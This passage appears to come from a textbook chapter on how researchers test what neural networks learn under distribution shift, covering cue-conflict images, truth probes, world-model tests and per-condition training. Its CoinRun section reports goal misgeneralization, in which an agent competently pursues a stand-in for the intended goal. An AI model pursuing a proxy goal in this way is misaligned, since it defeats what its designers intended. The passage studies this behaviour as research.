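Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture or the data produced this preference by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer predicted the class, but the overall shape mostly survived. A network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary pictures but only 10% of repainted ones, which confirms that repainting removed most of the useful local detail.

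A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape in 81% of its counted answers on the cue-conflict images, up from 22%. So the architecture can learn to follow shape, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that ImageNet, not the network's design, caused the texture bias.

The retrained network is weaker evidence about what the first one had learned, for the same reason as in the two-number example. It also started from the weights of a network already trained on ImageNet, so it is not a clean case of separate training. The second round of training might have built new shape features or given more weight to existing ones, and the 81% is compatible with either.

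Geirhos and colleagues also report that the retrained network coped better with almost every distortion they tried, such as added noise and low contrast, though it had trained on none of them. They attribute this to its shape-based representation. But in their own tests on a larger benchmark of 15 corruptions, the average error score, where lower is better, was 76.7 for the ordinary network, 77.3 for the network trained only on repainted pictures, and 69.3 for one trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures. If following shape were what made a network robust, the network trained only on repainted pictures should have clearly beaten the ordinary one.

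### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the cue-conflict experiment. First, the "texture" that style transfer carries over includes colour and pieces of local shape, such as parts of contours. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture than the shape class. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

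Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disturbs the global arrangement, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local parts. They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from a list of written class names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

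| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on images and text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

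The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias, and that modern training can greatly reduce their reliance on local shape.

The comparison between columns is less secure than the comparison between rows, where the people and all the networks saw the same altered pictures. Burgert and colleagues found from image measurements that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape signal. A network could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because the shuffle removed more. They acknowledge that suppression is never complete and that shuffling adds artefacts of its own, such as block edges.

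### Why forced choice and removal can disagree

A network can show a strong preference for one cue in a forced choice and still lose no accuracy when that cue is removed. Suppose the single layer from the two-number example has weights (0.55, 0.45), which fit the coupled training data exactly, and a test records only the sign of its output. The output is 0.1 on (1, −1) and −0.1 on (−1, 1). The sign follows x₁ both times, so a cue-conflict test gives a 100% preference for x₁.

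The removal test sets one of the two numbers to 0 in the coupled inputs. Without x₂ the output is 0.55x₁, and without x₁ it is 0.45x₂. Both have the correct sign on every input. By this test, the layer doesn't depend on x₁, even though the output took x₁'s sign whenever the two numbers conflicted.

A forced choice measures which cue has more influence when both are present and disagree, even if the difference is tiny. Removal measures whether the remaining cues are enough for a correct answer. The scoring rule matters too. If an answer counts only when the output is larger than 0.5 in size, removing x₂ still costs nothing, but removing x₁ now costs everything. (Burgert and colleagues did require a probability above 0.5, but report nearly identical patterns when they simply took the top answer.)

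So ResNet-50 can classify by texture in 78% of conflicts and still keep 80% of its accuracy after smoothing. The two studies also draw the line between shape and texture in different places. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. A network that recognises objects by small parts could therefore look texture-biased in their study and dependent on local shape in the study by Burgert and colleagues, who suggest that this may have happened. Both sets of results fit a ResNet-50 that depends much more on local detail than on global arrangement, so the studies disagree less than their titles imply.

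Neither test shows how the network represents shape. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the deeper layers of CNNs contain shape features, but that the networks did not consistently use them to classify images. Classifying the cat with elephant skin as an elephant is therefore poor evidence that the network has no representation of the cat's shape.

### The coin at the end of the level

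Cue conflicts also arise in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right and going to the coin earned the same reward. When they tested the agents with the coin at a random place the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

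Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Their agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so a low score alone would have been misleading about what had failed.

Several goals would explain the behaviour, including "go right" and "go to the end wall". To separate these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent carried on through it all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "go right" and rules out "stop at the wall".

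The same agent was trained using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The actor and critic followed different stand-ins for the coin, which complicates any statement about what the agent had learned.

Langosco and colleagues also tested a conflict between colour and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

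Later CoinRun experiments show that getting the coin in many levels is weak evidence that an agent has even partly learned to seek coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the remaining gap, and when the researchers watched the agent, it moved right past the coin.

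Varying the coin's position during training makes agents more likely to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere. These are new agents, so their behaviour shows that the architecture and training method can produce coin-seeking. It doesn't show whether the original agent's activations registered the coin but its actions didn't depend on it, or whether that agent never distinguished the coin at all.

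### Taxi routes with forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used behaviour to test for a more elaborate structure, a street map. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest", and the transformer learned to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. (A third, trained on noisy shortest paths, behaved much like the first.)

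On ordinary tests, nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes that the shortest-paths model produced were truly the shortest. Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map, and they illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disk into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

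They therefore forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, making sure the destination could still be reached. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-paths model's routes were valid. A 1% chance of a detour at each step cut this to 66%, and a 10% chance cut it to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, with 93% of routes valid at a 50% chance of a detour, but only 51% at a 75% chance.

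Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes. The random-walk model's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added errors to real routes at the same rate as the model's, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's. They inferred from these tests that the models' internal representation of the city was incoherent, and that the failures under detours resulted from this incoherence.

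### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacities a mind has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines, asking when a difference in behaviour between people and machines reflects a deep disparity in capacity and when a machine's failure is only superficial. A taxi model that fails on detours might have no usable map, which would be a limit of competence, or it might have a good map but fail to track its position on it, which would be a failure of performance.

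For the random-walk model, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found strong evidence of the second. They found a direction in the model's activations for each intersection. Reading the taxi's position from these directions was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. To check that the model uses these directions, they edited the activations so that the taxi's encoded position moved to a neighbouring intersection, one move from the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials.

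Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to overlap between the directions that represent the thousands of intersections. On unusual rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger than it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happens most when a ride is already long and the destination is still far away, which is very rare in training.

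To test this explanation, they added the correct position signal after every move. Success on their version of the 75% detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The 63.1% is higher than the 51% in the 2024 study, so the two versions of the test are not directly comparable. The improvement supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed with the signal added.

The result also undermines a subtler behavioural test. Vafa and colleagues had reasoned that a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The random-walk model often didn't. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct intersection from the model's activations after both routes. They attribute the failures to the continuations,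 which took the model into the same difficult kind of ride.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as recovering a map. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by outputs alone, so a model recovers the world if the sequences it can produce are exactly the valid ones. The random-walk model doesn't meet that definition, whatever its activations contain. The later work overturns only the further inference that this model's bad routes imply a bad internal map.

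It doesn't overturn that step for the shortest-paths model. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of its intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and its success rate on their detour test was 0.0%. A missing or very patchy map remains a plausible explanation for its failure, so the two models probably failed the same behavioural test for different reasons. But Vafa and colleagues had fitted a linear probe that found this model's current intersection in 91% of examples, so the model evidently held some information about position.

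### Changing one thing at a time

A forced detour replaces a turn, lengthens the ride and usually leaves the taxi farther from its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that individual forced turns disturbed the model's internal representations no more than ordinary turns did, and that the damage came from the long rides, far from the destination, that repeated forcing produced. A test that changed only the turn might have led to a different conclusion about the map.

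Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tried to separate such changes. The models predict the next state of a small simulated world in which several agents move, for example through two doors they must open in order. Ghosh tested the models, without retraining them, in seven altered layouts and divided each model's error by its error in its training layout. A ratio of 1 means the model predicted as accurately in the altered layout as in the training one.

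In the three layouts that rearranged the space, the median ratio for predicting movement was 1.9 for models trained on almost purely expert behaviour and 5.3 for models trained on almost purely random actions. Another alteration, called Wrap, kept the geometry and changed only the rule that determines the next state, and the ratio stayed at about 1.0. Ghosh calls this the decisive control and concludes that the large errors came from unfamiliar coordinates, not from a fragile model of the dynamics.

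The contrast is evidence that the coordinates caused the failure, but it is weaker evidence that the models had learned the dynamics well, because a model with fixed weights can't have learned a rule that appears only at test time. If its average error didn't change, the new rule probably affected few of the scored predictions.

Keeping the geometry fixed also doesn't guarantee that the agents visit the same places. In one of Ghosh's other alterations, a closed red door confined the agent, and the best model's error fell to 0.16 times its original value. The test had become easier even though the layout was the same. To rule out unfamiliar coordinates, a researcher would have to match the positions visited as well as the map.

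Ghosh's results also limit what success on shifted inputs can prove. Some of the models had a mask that weighted each input by the evidence that it causes the quantity being predicted. A model without this mask, trained on the same data, predicted about as well as the masked one, even when the agents followed adversarial policies far from anything in the demonstrations. But in a stretched version of the two-door world, where agents could see only part of their surroundings, the masked model's error was 0.53 times that of the unmasked model.

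## Reading one trained model's internal representations under shift

Beckmann and colleagues found the taxi model's map by reading its activations, after its routes had suggested it had none. Researchers can use probes to run the same kind of check on other networks and other unfamiliar inputs. But a probe's score can fall for several reasons, only some of which concern what the network learned.

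### What frozen and refitted probes can show

The baseline is a probe's score on familiar inputs held out from fitting. The researcher then compares the scores of this frozen probe and a refitted one on shifted inputs. If the baseline was good, these two scores can combine in three main ways.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What the pair of results supports |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The direction found on familiar inputs still predicts the property. |
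| Fails | Succeeds | The activations still contain the property, but reading it takes different weights. |
| Fails | Fails | The property is absent from this layer, or this kind of probe can't read it. |

(If only the frozen probe succeeds, there were probably too few shifted inputs to fit a new one well.)

A network can produce the pair of results in the middle row without changing how it arranges information, as network A does in the two-number example. Researchers usually take these results to mean that the network has kept the information but rearranged it, as Ruiz and colleagues concluded about the robot controller.

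When both probes fail, the researcher can try other layers or a more flexible probe, although a flexible enough probe may compute the property rather than detect it in the representation. The information may also be missing from the input, as when a typo removes the word that made a statement true, in which case no probe on any network could succeed.

Success also depends on the choice of metric. For a property with two values, such as true or false, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to every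 score would leave it at 0.75. But a rule that labels statements true when they score above 0.5 would then label all of them true.

### Truth probes on altered statements

Haller and colleagues tested whether language models' internal signals of truth survive changes of wording. Most earlier studies had fitted a probe on one dataset and applied it to another. Haller and colleagues argue that this measures how well the probe generalises, not how generally the model can use its knowledge. They therefore fitted and tested new probes on each altered version of their data, more than 2,000 in all, across ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

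The abstract refers to five datasets, but the methods and results sections cover the same four. True-False contains simple factual statements. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) contain multiple-choice questions, which the researchers turned into statements by joining each question to one of its candidate answers.

They altered the statements in five ways:

- they made between one and five random character edits, as typos;
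- they inserted stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters;
- they negated the statement, which reverses whether it is true;
- they reordered the clauses in the manner of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character;
- they translated the statement into French or Spanish by machine.

They used three readouts for each version. Two were probes, one linear and one a small neural network, applied to the activations at the statement's last token. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, so this readout measures the model's behaviour.

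They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is exp(−average log p), where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and less expected text has a higher perplexity. Perplexity stands in for a direct comparison with the training data, which most developers don't publish. For OLMo, whose training data are public, versions with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data (a correlation of −0.69).

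All three readouts of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, but their AUC fell as the statements became less familiar. The table gives the slope of AUC against perplexity; a more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Model and readout | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
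| Llama 3.1 8B, nonlinear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, nonlinear probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B, nonlinear probe | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text swaps the linear and nonlinear values for True-False.)

The downward trend is better supported than the comparisons between models. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1, so these numbers must be in some other unit. If that unit still depends on perplexity, a model whose perplexity rises less on typos will have a steeper slope for the same fall in AUC, which might explain some of the 70B model's apparent fragility.

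A flat slope is ambiguous too, because a probe that starts near chance can't get much worse. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison because its AUC started at only 0.59. The linear probes on Gemma 3 4B have slopes of 0.00 on all four datasets, which could mean that they are perfectly robust or that they never worked.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations of truth are themselves brittle and depend on how closely a statement resembles the training data. They think this probably helps explain why trivial changes in wording affect benchmark scores, though they don't rule out other causes.

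### Did the altered statements keep their meaning?

Because the researchers trained a new probe for each version, a mismatch between an old probe and new activations can't explain the decline. But they chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, and they always read the last token, so the information could have moved to another layer or token.

A more basic problem is that random edits can damage the statement. Changing one digit can make a correct date wrong, and changing a few letters can make a city's name unrecognisable. Suppose the edits turn 10% of the true statements into false ones and leave the false ones false. Someone who judged every altered statement correctly would then have an AUC of 0.95 against the original labels, because those 10% would tie with the false statements. Haller and colleagues describe their alterations as preserving meaning,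 but they report no test of whether people could still judge the altered statements. Perplexity can't show whether the meaning survived, because it rises both when a typo makes a statement look odd and when it destroys the content.

The results for different topics raise a similar doubt, because question length could explain some of the steepest declines. High-school world history and sociology start with similar AUCs, 0.83 and 0.80, but their slopes are −2.04 and −0.57. The history questions are more than ten times as long, so an alteration that adds a punctuation mark every few characters adds far more marks to them. Haller and colleagues mention that topics with long sentences are sometimes less robust. They also find that topics with lower perplexity aren't reliably more robust, and suggest that more training data may not help.

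Typos can't account for every drop in AUC, because translation lowered it without measurably raising perplexity. Lost information is a weaker explanation for the drop under translation, because a competent translation keeps the facts, although machine translation makes mistakes. But this result also counts against the claim that truth becomes less readable as text becomes less familiar, at least if perplexity measures unfamiliarity.

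Negation had no effect on the AUC of either activation probe, but it lowered that of P(True). The model's answers became less reliable even though its activations still separated true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues take this as evidence of a robust representation and attribute earlier failures on negated text to the use of frozen probes. However, negating every statement reverses every label, so a refitted probe could succeed by detecting whether the original statement was true and giving the opposite answer. Its success doesn't show that the model represents the truth of the negated sentence.

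To test whether the decline came from facts the model had never learned, the researchers selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The AUC was higher on these questions, but it fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 for the nonlinear probe, compared with −0.53 on the full set. So the decline persists on facts that the model can produce in a standard test. But the model answered those questions in their original form. If it also answered the altered versions correctly while the probes failed, the problem would lie in the readout. If the model and the probes both failed, the altered text might no longer contain the question.

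The experiment is good evidence that a statement's truth is harder to read at this layer and token when its wording is altered. To conclude that the knowledge is brittle, we would also need to measure how well people can judge the altered statements and how well the model answers them.

### Probes that fail on ordinary text

Refitting helps more in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, where the probes predict whether a language model's own answer or summary is correct. The paper scores each probe by how much progressively discarding the outputs it rates least reliable improves the quality of the rest. The best possible ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

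A small neural network reading a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.63 on short answers when its training examples came from the same dataset as the test. It scored 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.35 after training only on datasets for a different task. On long answers, the three scores were 0.32, 0.03 and 0.12. The probability Llama gave to its own answer, which needs no training examples, scored 0.57 on short answers.

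The researchers also fitted simple linear models to the activations. On TriviaQA, the predictions of a linear model fitted on the same dataset had a rank correlation of 0.54 with correctness. This fell to 0.26 for one fitted on the mixture and 0.27 for one fitted on a different task. They conclude that the activations still contain information about correctness, but that the relation between the two changes from one dataset to another. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, the correlation was only 0.35 even within the dataset, so there was less to transfer.

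This is compatible with the results on altered statements, because the two studies use different kinds of shift. Haller and colleagues made the text unfamiliar to the language model and fitted new probes to the altered text. In the later study, the language model reads ordinary questions and articles, which are out-of-distribution only for the probe. A frozen probe can fail there even if the language model works normally on every dataset. The paper acknowledges that its shifts combine changes in task, subject, answer length and difficulty, so its results can't show which of them causes the failure.

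Some of the failure comes from choices about the probe that barely matter on familiar data. Averaged over Llama and Gemma models, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.58 within a dataset and 0.25 after training on a different task, while a probe on the last layer scored 0.52 and −0.05. Of two linear probes on the same middle-layer activations, one fitted by gradient descent scored 0.26 after training on a different task, while one fitted by solving the least-squares equations directly scored 0.05. As in the two-number example, the fitting method helps determine which of the available directions the probe uses, and only some of those directions still work on a different task.

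A probe's score can depend more on how a correct answer is defined than on the distribution shift. One probe, trained on long answers graded by GPT-5, scored 0.69 on the same dataset when GPT-5 also graded the test answers, but −0.08 when the grades came from AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. A researcher who changed both the dataset and the grading method could mistake this disagreement between graders for a change in the model's representation.

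### When the model changes and the inputs stay the same

Frozen probes can also test whether further training has moved a representation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted linear probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones on four base models, which are language models not yet trained as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model further on reasoning text from a stronger model.

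The main test set contained 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as "kill" for both a computer process and a person. For each model, Tsatsos calculated a safety direction, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees but barely changed the frozen probes' performance. Their AUCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and the changes on the distilled models ranged from −0.011 to 0.010.

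A linear probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along the probe's direction. Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two equally round clouds, and the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ. A frozen probe then keeps cos θ of the original separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees. If a refitted probe would have an AUC of 0.95, the frozen one would still have about 0.92, so the AUC can fall only slightly even when the angle is large.

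The frozen probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation that probes fitted on the distilled models achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. This may be because some of the rotation went into directions that the probes don't use. Tsatsos treats the result as exploratory because it rests on four model families and one distillation method.

Tsatsos measured loss separately from rotation by comparing the frozen probes with refitted ones, whose AUCs were only 0.006 to 0.033 higher on the distilled models. The refitted probes also did slightly better than the original probes had on the base models, so distillation had not made the distinction harder to detect. The rotation was not specific to safety, since most of the 38 other directions he built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

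A probe can fail in practice even when its AUC is stable. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models, and between 38% and 68% on the distilled ones. Their AUC on this set changed by no more than 0.042. The scores mostly kept their order, but many crossed the fixed threshold.

The same false alarms suggest that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt looks harmful. A classifier that used only the prompt text had an AUC of 0.728 on the first set, well below the probes, and 0.640 on the second, where the base-model probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. Successful transfer is evidence that distillation preserved the cues the probes used, but some of those cues may have little to do with whether a request is actually harmful.

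### Activations that shrink

Unfamiliar inputs can change the size of activations as well as their direction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, networks' outputs often approach a constant close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, this means a probability of about 10% for each class.

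Kang and colleagues found this pattern on eight image and text datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. To explain it, they examined small image classifiers on rotated digits and noisy photographs. Activations from the unfamiliar images lay more outside the directions to which a layer's weights respond strongly, so the weighted sums shrank, especially in later layers. The output then depended mostly on the constants each layer adds. They also calculated what a late layer would pass on if its input were zero, and the result was close to the constant prediction.

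A frozen probe can fail when activations shrink, even if their directions stay the same. Suppose a probe predicts a numerical property perfectly, the property averages zero, and every activation shrinks to a fifth of its usual size. The predictions also shrink to a fifth, so R² falls from 1 to 0.36. But their order doesn't change, so the AUC for separating positive from negative values would still be 1. A refitted probe can restore R² by using weights five times as large, unless the signal is now too small relative to the noise or a penalty keeps the weights small.

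A constant output is also a poor guide to what a network has learned. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that makes the constant prediction will decline. As the images became less familiar, these networks declined more often, whereas ordinary classifiers almost never did. Shrinking activations and a suitable loss function are enough to produce this caution, so it need not depend on a learned representation of unfamiliarity.

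Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to cause errors), and say they don't fully understand when the pattern holds. The only language model they tested was DistilBERT, which is small by current standards. The result may not hold for all networks, but it is a reason to check the size of activations before interpreting a failed probe.

### When the test changes the network

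Frozen and refitted probes both leave the network's weights unchanged. Another common test is fine-tuning, which trains the network further to predict the property of interest and measures how well it does. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy the structure it is supposed to detect. It usually adds a new output layer with random weights, and that layer's early errors can push the rest of the network away from an already useful representation.

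Internò and colleagues draw their main evidence from orbital mechanics. They test whether a network trained to predict how bodies move contains the gravitational force, which weakens with the square of the distance, in its activations. Linear probes on the unchanged network recovered the force on out-of-distribution orbits with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, in a replication of a 2025 experiment by Vafa and others, the correlation was about 0.05. Internò and colleagues report that fine-tuning changed the later layers most. The network had stopped using speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and relied on constants such as mass.

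Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by teaching the network the quantity being tested for. Internò and colleagues tested whether total internal energy could be read from networks that predict the next state of simulated fluids. In a supernova simulation, which the networks predicted poorly, full fine-tuning still gave an average error of only 18.3%, though with an uncertainty of 18.5 points. They interpret this as the network learning the energy during fine-tuning. But in a simulation of turbulent gas, the correlation was 0.81 after fine-tuning and 0.83 for a linear probe of the unchanged network, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause a collapse.

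Their preferred test, linear probing, also has limits. They derive an upper bound on the probe's error that grows with the network's own prediction error and with the curvature of the property, meaning how far it departs from a linear function of the physical state. The probe may therefore fail on a strongly curved property even when the network predicts the system well.

The recovered internal energy of the turbulent gas is weak evidence that the network learned a physical law. This energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole simulation, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. The probe applied the same weights at every location and summed the results, so a probe of the same form applied directly to the input could calculate the current energy exactly without any learned physics. The paper instead compared the probe with a linear regression on the whole flattened input,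 which had a correlation of only 0.32.

The orbital result is stronger evidence that fine-tuning can hide information, but fine-tuning is still useful. Vafa and others designed their experiment to test a network's inductive biases. If fine-tuning leads the network to ignore speed and distance, that is a finding about how it learns from those examples, even though the original activations contained the force. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is more like training a separate model than reading an existing one, although the new model starts from the old model's weights.

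## Training a separate model for each condition

Training a separate model for each condition avoids the inherited weights that complicate fine-tuning. Ideally, the researcher changes only one property of the training data, keeps the architecture, amount of data and training method the same, and repeats each condition with several random seeds.

### One network for each distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) provide an early example in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They first compared people with three released image classifiers on photographs with twelve kinds of distortion, and people did better on nearly all of them. To see whether training could close the gap, they then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion. The copies sorted photographs into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

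These specialised networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on. On other distortions, they did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs in a few cases and worse in others. Networks trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, were close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out, still got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

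We should not call the last network robust to noise, because noisy photographs are its in-distribution inputs. Its score shows that the noise leaves enough information in the picture to recognise the object, and that ResNet-50 can learn to use it. The score would be the same whether a network trained on clean photographs got 5% or 95% of the noisy ones right, so that network has to be tested separately.

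Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of uniform noise and one other distortion. These networks did better than the specialised ones, even on a few distortions that neither kind had seen in training. However, they had trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with 200 passes, so the researchers suggest that longer training may explain most of the gain. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) includes the networks trained on a single distortion in a comparison of people's and machines' mistakes.

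### What the design identifies

Write A(D, s) for the network that training method A produces from data D with random seed s, and m for any measurement of a network, such as its accuracy or a probe's score. The separate-training design estimates

average over s of [m(A(D₁, s)) − m(A(D₂, s))]

This comparison measures how changing the training data from D₂ to D₁ affects what training tends to produce. The effect is causal because the researcher chose the data, but it is an effect on a population of networks. It doesn't measure what another network contains if that network was already trained on other data.

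If another network was trained with the same method and the same kind of data as one of the conditions, the results from that condition's networks are a reasonable basis for predicting its behavior. The prediction is less reliable the more those results vary between seeds.

The two-number example shows how large the risk of using one seed per condition can be. On (1, −1), where the correct answer is 1, a layer trained on coupled points outputs the difference between its starting weights. If each starting weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and about 8% of coupled layers output 1 or more. A researcher who trained one layer per condition might get one of these and see no sign that coupling did any harm. With 20 layers per condition, the coupled layers' average output would be near 0, with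 a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between conditions would be obvious.

Geirhos and colleagues trained one network per distortion, so small differences between their networks may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 14% and 70%.

### Reading a train-by-test grid

If a researcher trains a separate network for each condition and tests every network under all the conditions, the results form a grid with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition. The diagonal cells hold in-distribution results, and the other cells hold out-of-distribution results.

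Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, built such a grid from simulated electron-microscope images. Their networks mark which pixels belong to a nanoparticle. Because the images were simulated, the researchers knew the correct label for every pixel and could change the imaging conditions while keeping the particles the same. They used eleven levels of defocus, from −25 to +25 nanometres; the particles have the least contrast at 0. They trained 3,520 networks in total, using 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each level and 20 random starts per combination.

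Such a grid is easy to misread because test conditions differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Here is a small example with invented numbers.

| Loss (lower is better) | Tested on clear images | Tested on faint images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Trained on faint images | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Each row keeps the networks fixed and changes the test images, as in design (a). In the bottom row, the loss falls from 0.30 in-distribution to 0.12 out-of-distribution because faint images are harder, though the drop can look like extraordinary robustness. Each column keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data. In the left column, networks trained on faint images do worse on clear images than networks trained on clear ones (0.12 against 0.05).

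In the real grid, networks trained at 0 nm had a lower loss on images at other levels of defocus than on images at 0 nm. Networks trained at other levels usually did worst on images at 0 nm. Images taken near 0 nm contain very little information about the particles, so the lower loss at other levels at least partly reflects easier test images. Otherwise, networks generally did best on images with an amount of defocus similar to that in their training images. They did nearly as well when the amount was the same but the sign was opposite, which surprised the authors because reversing the sign can turn bright areas dark.

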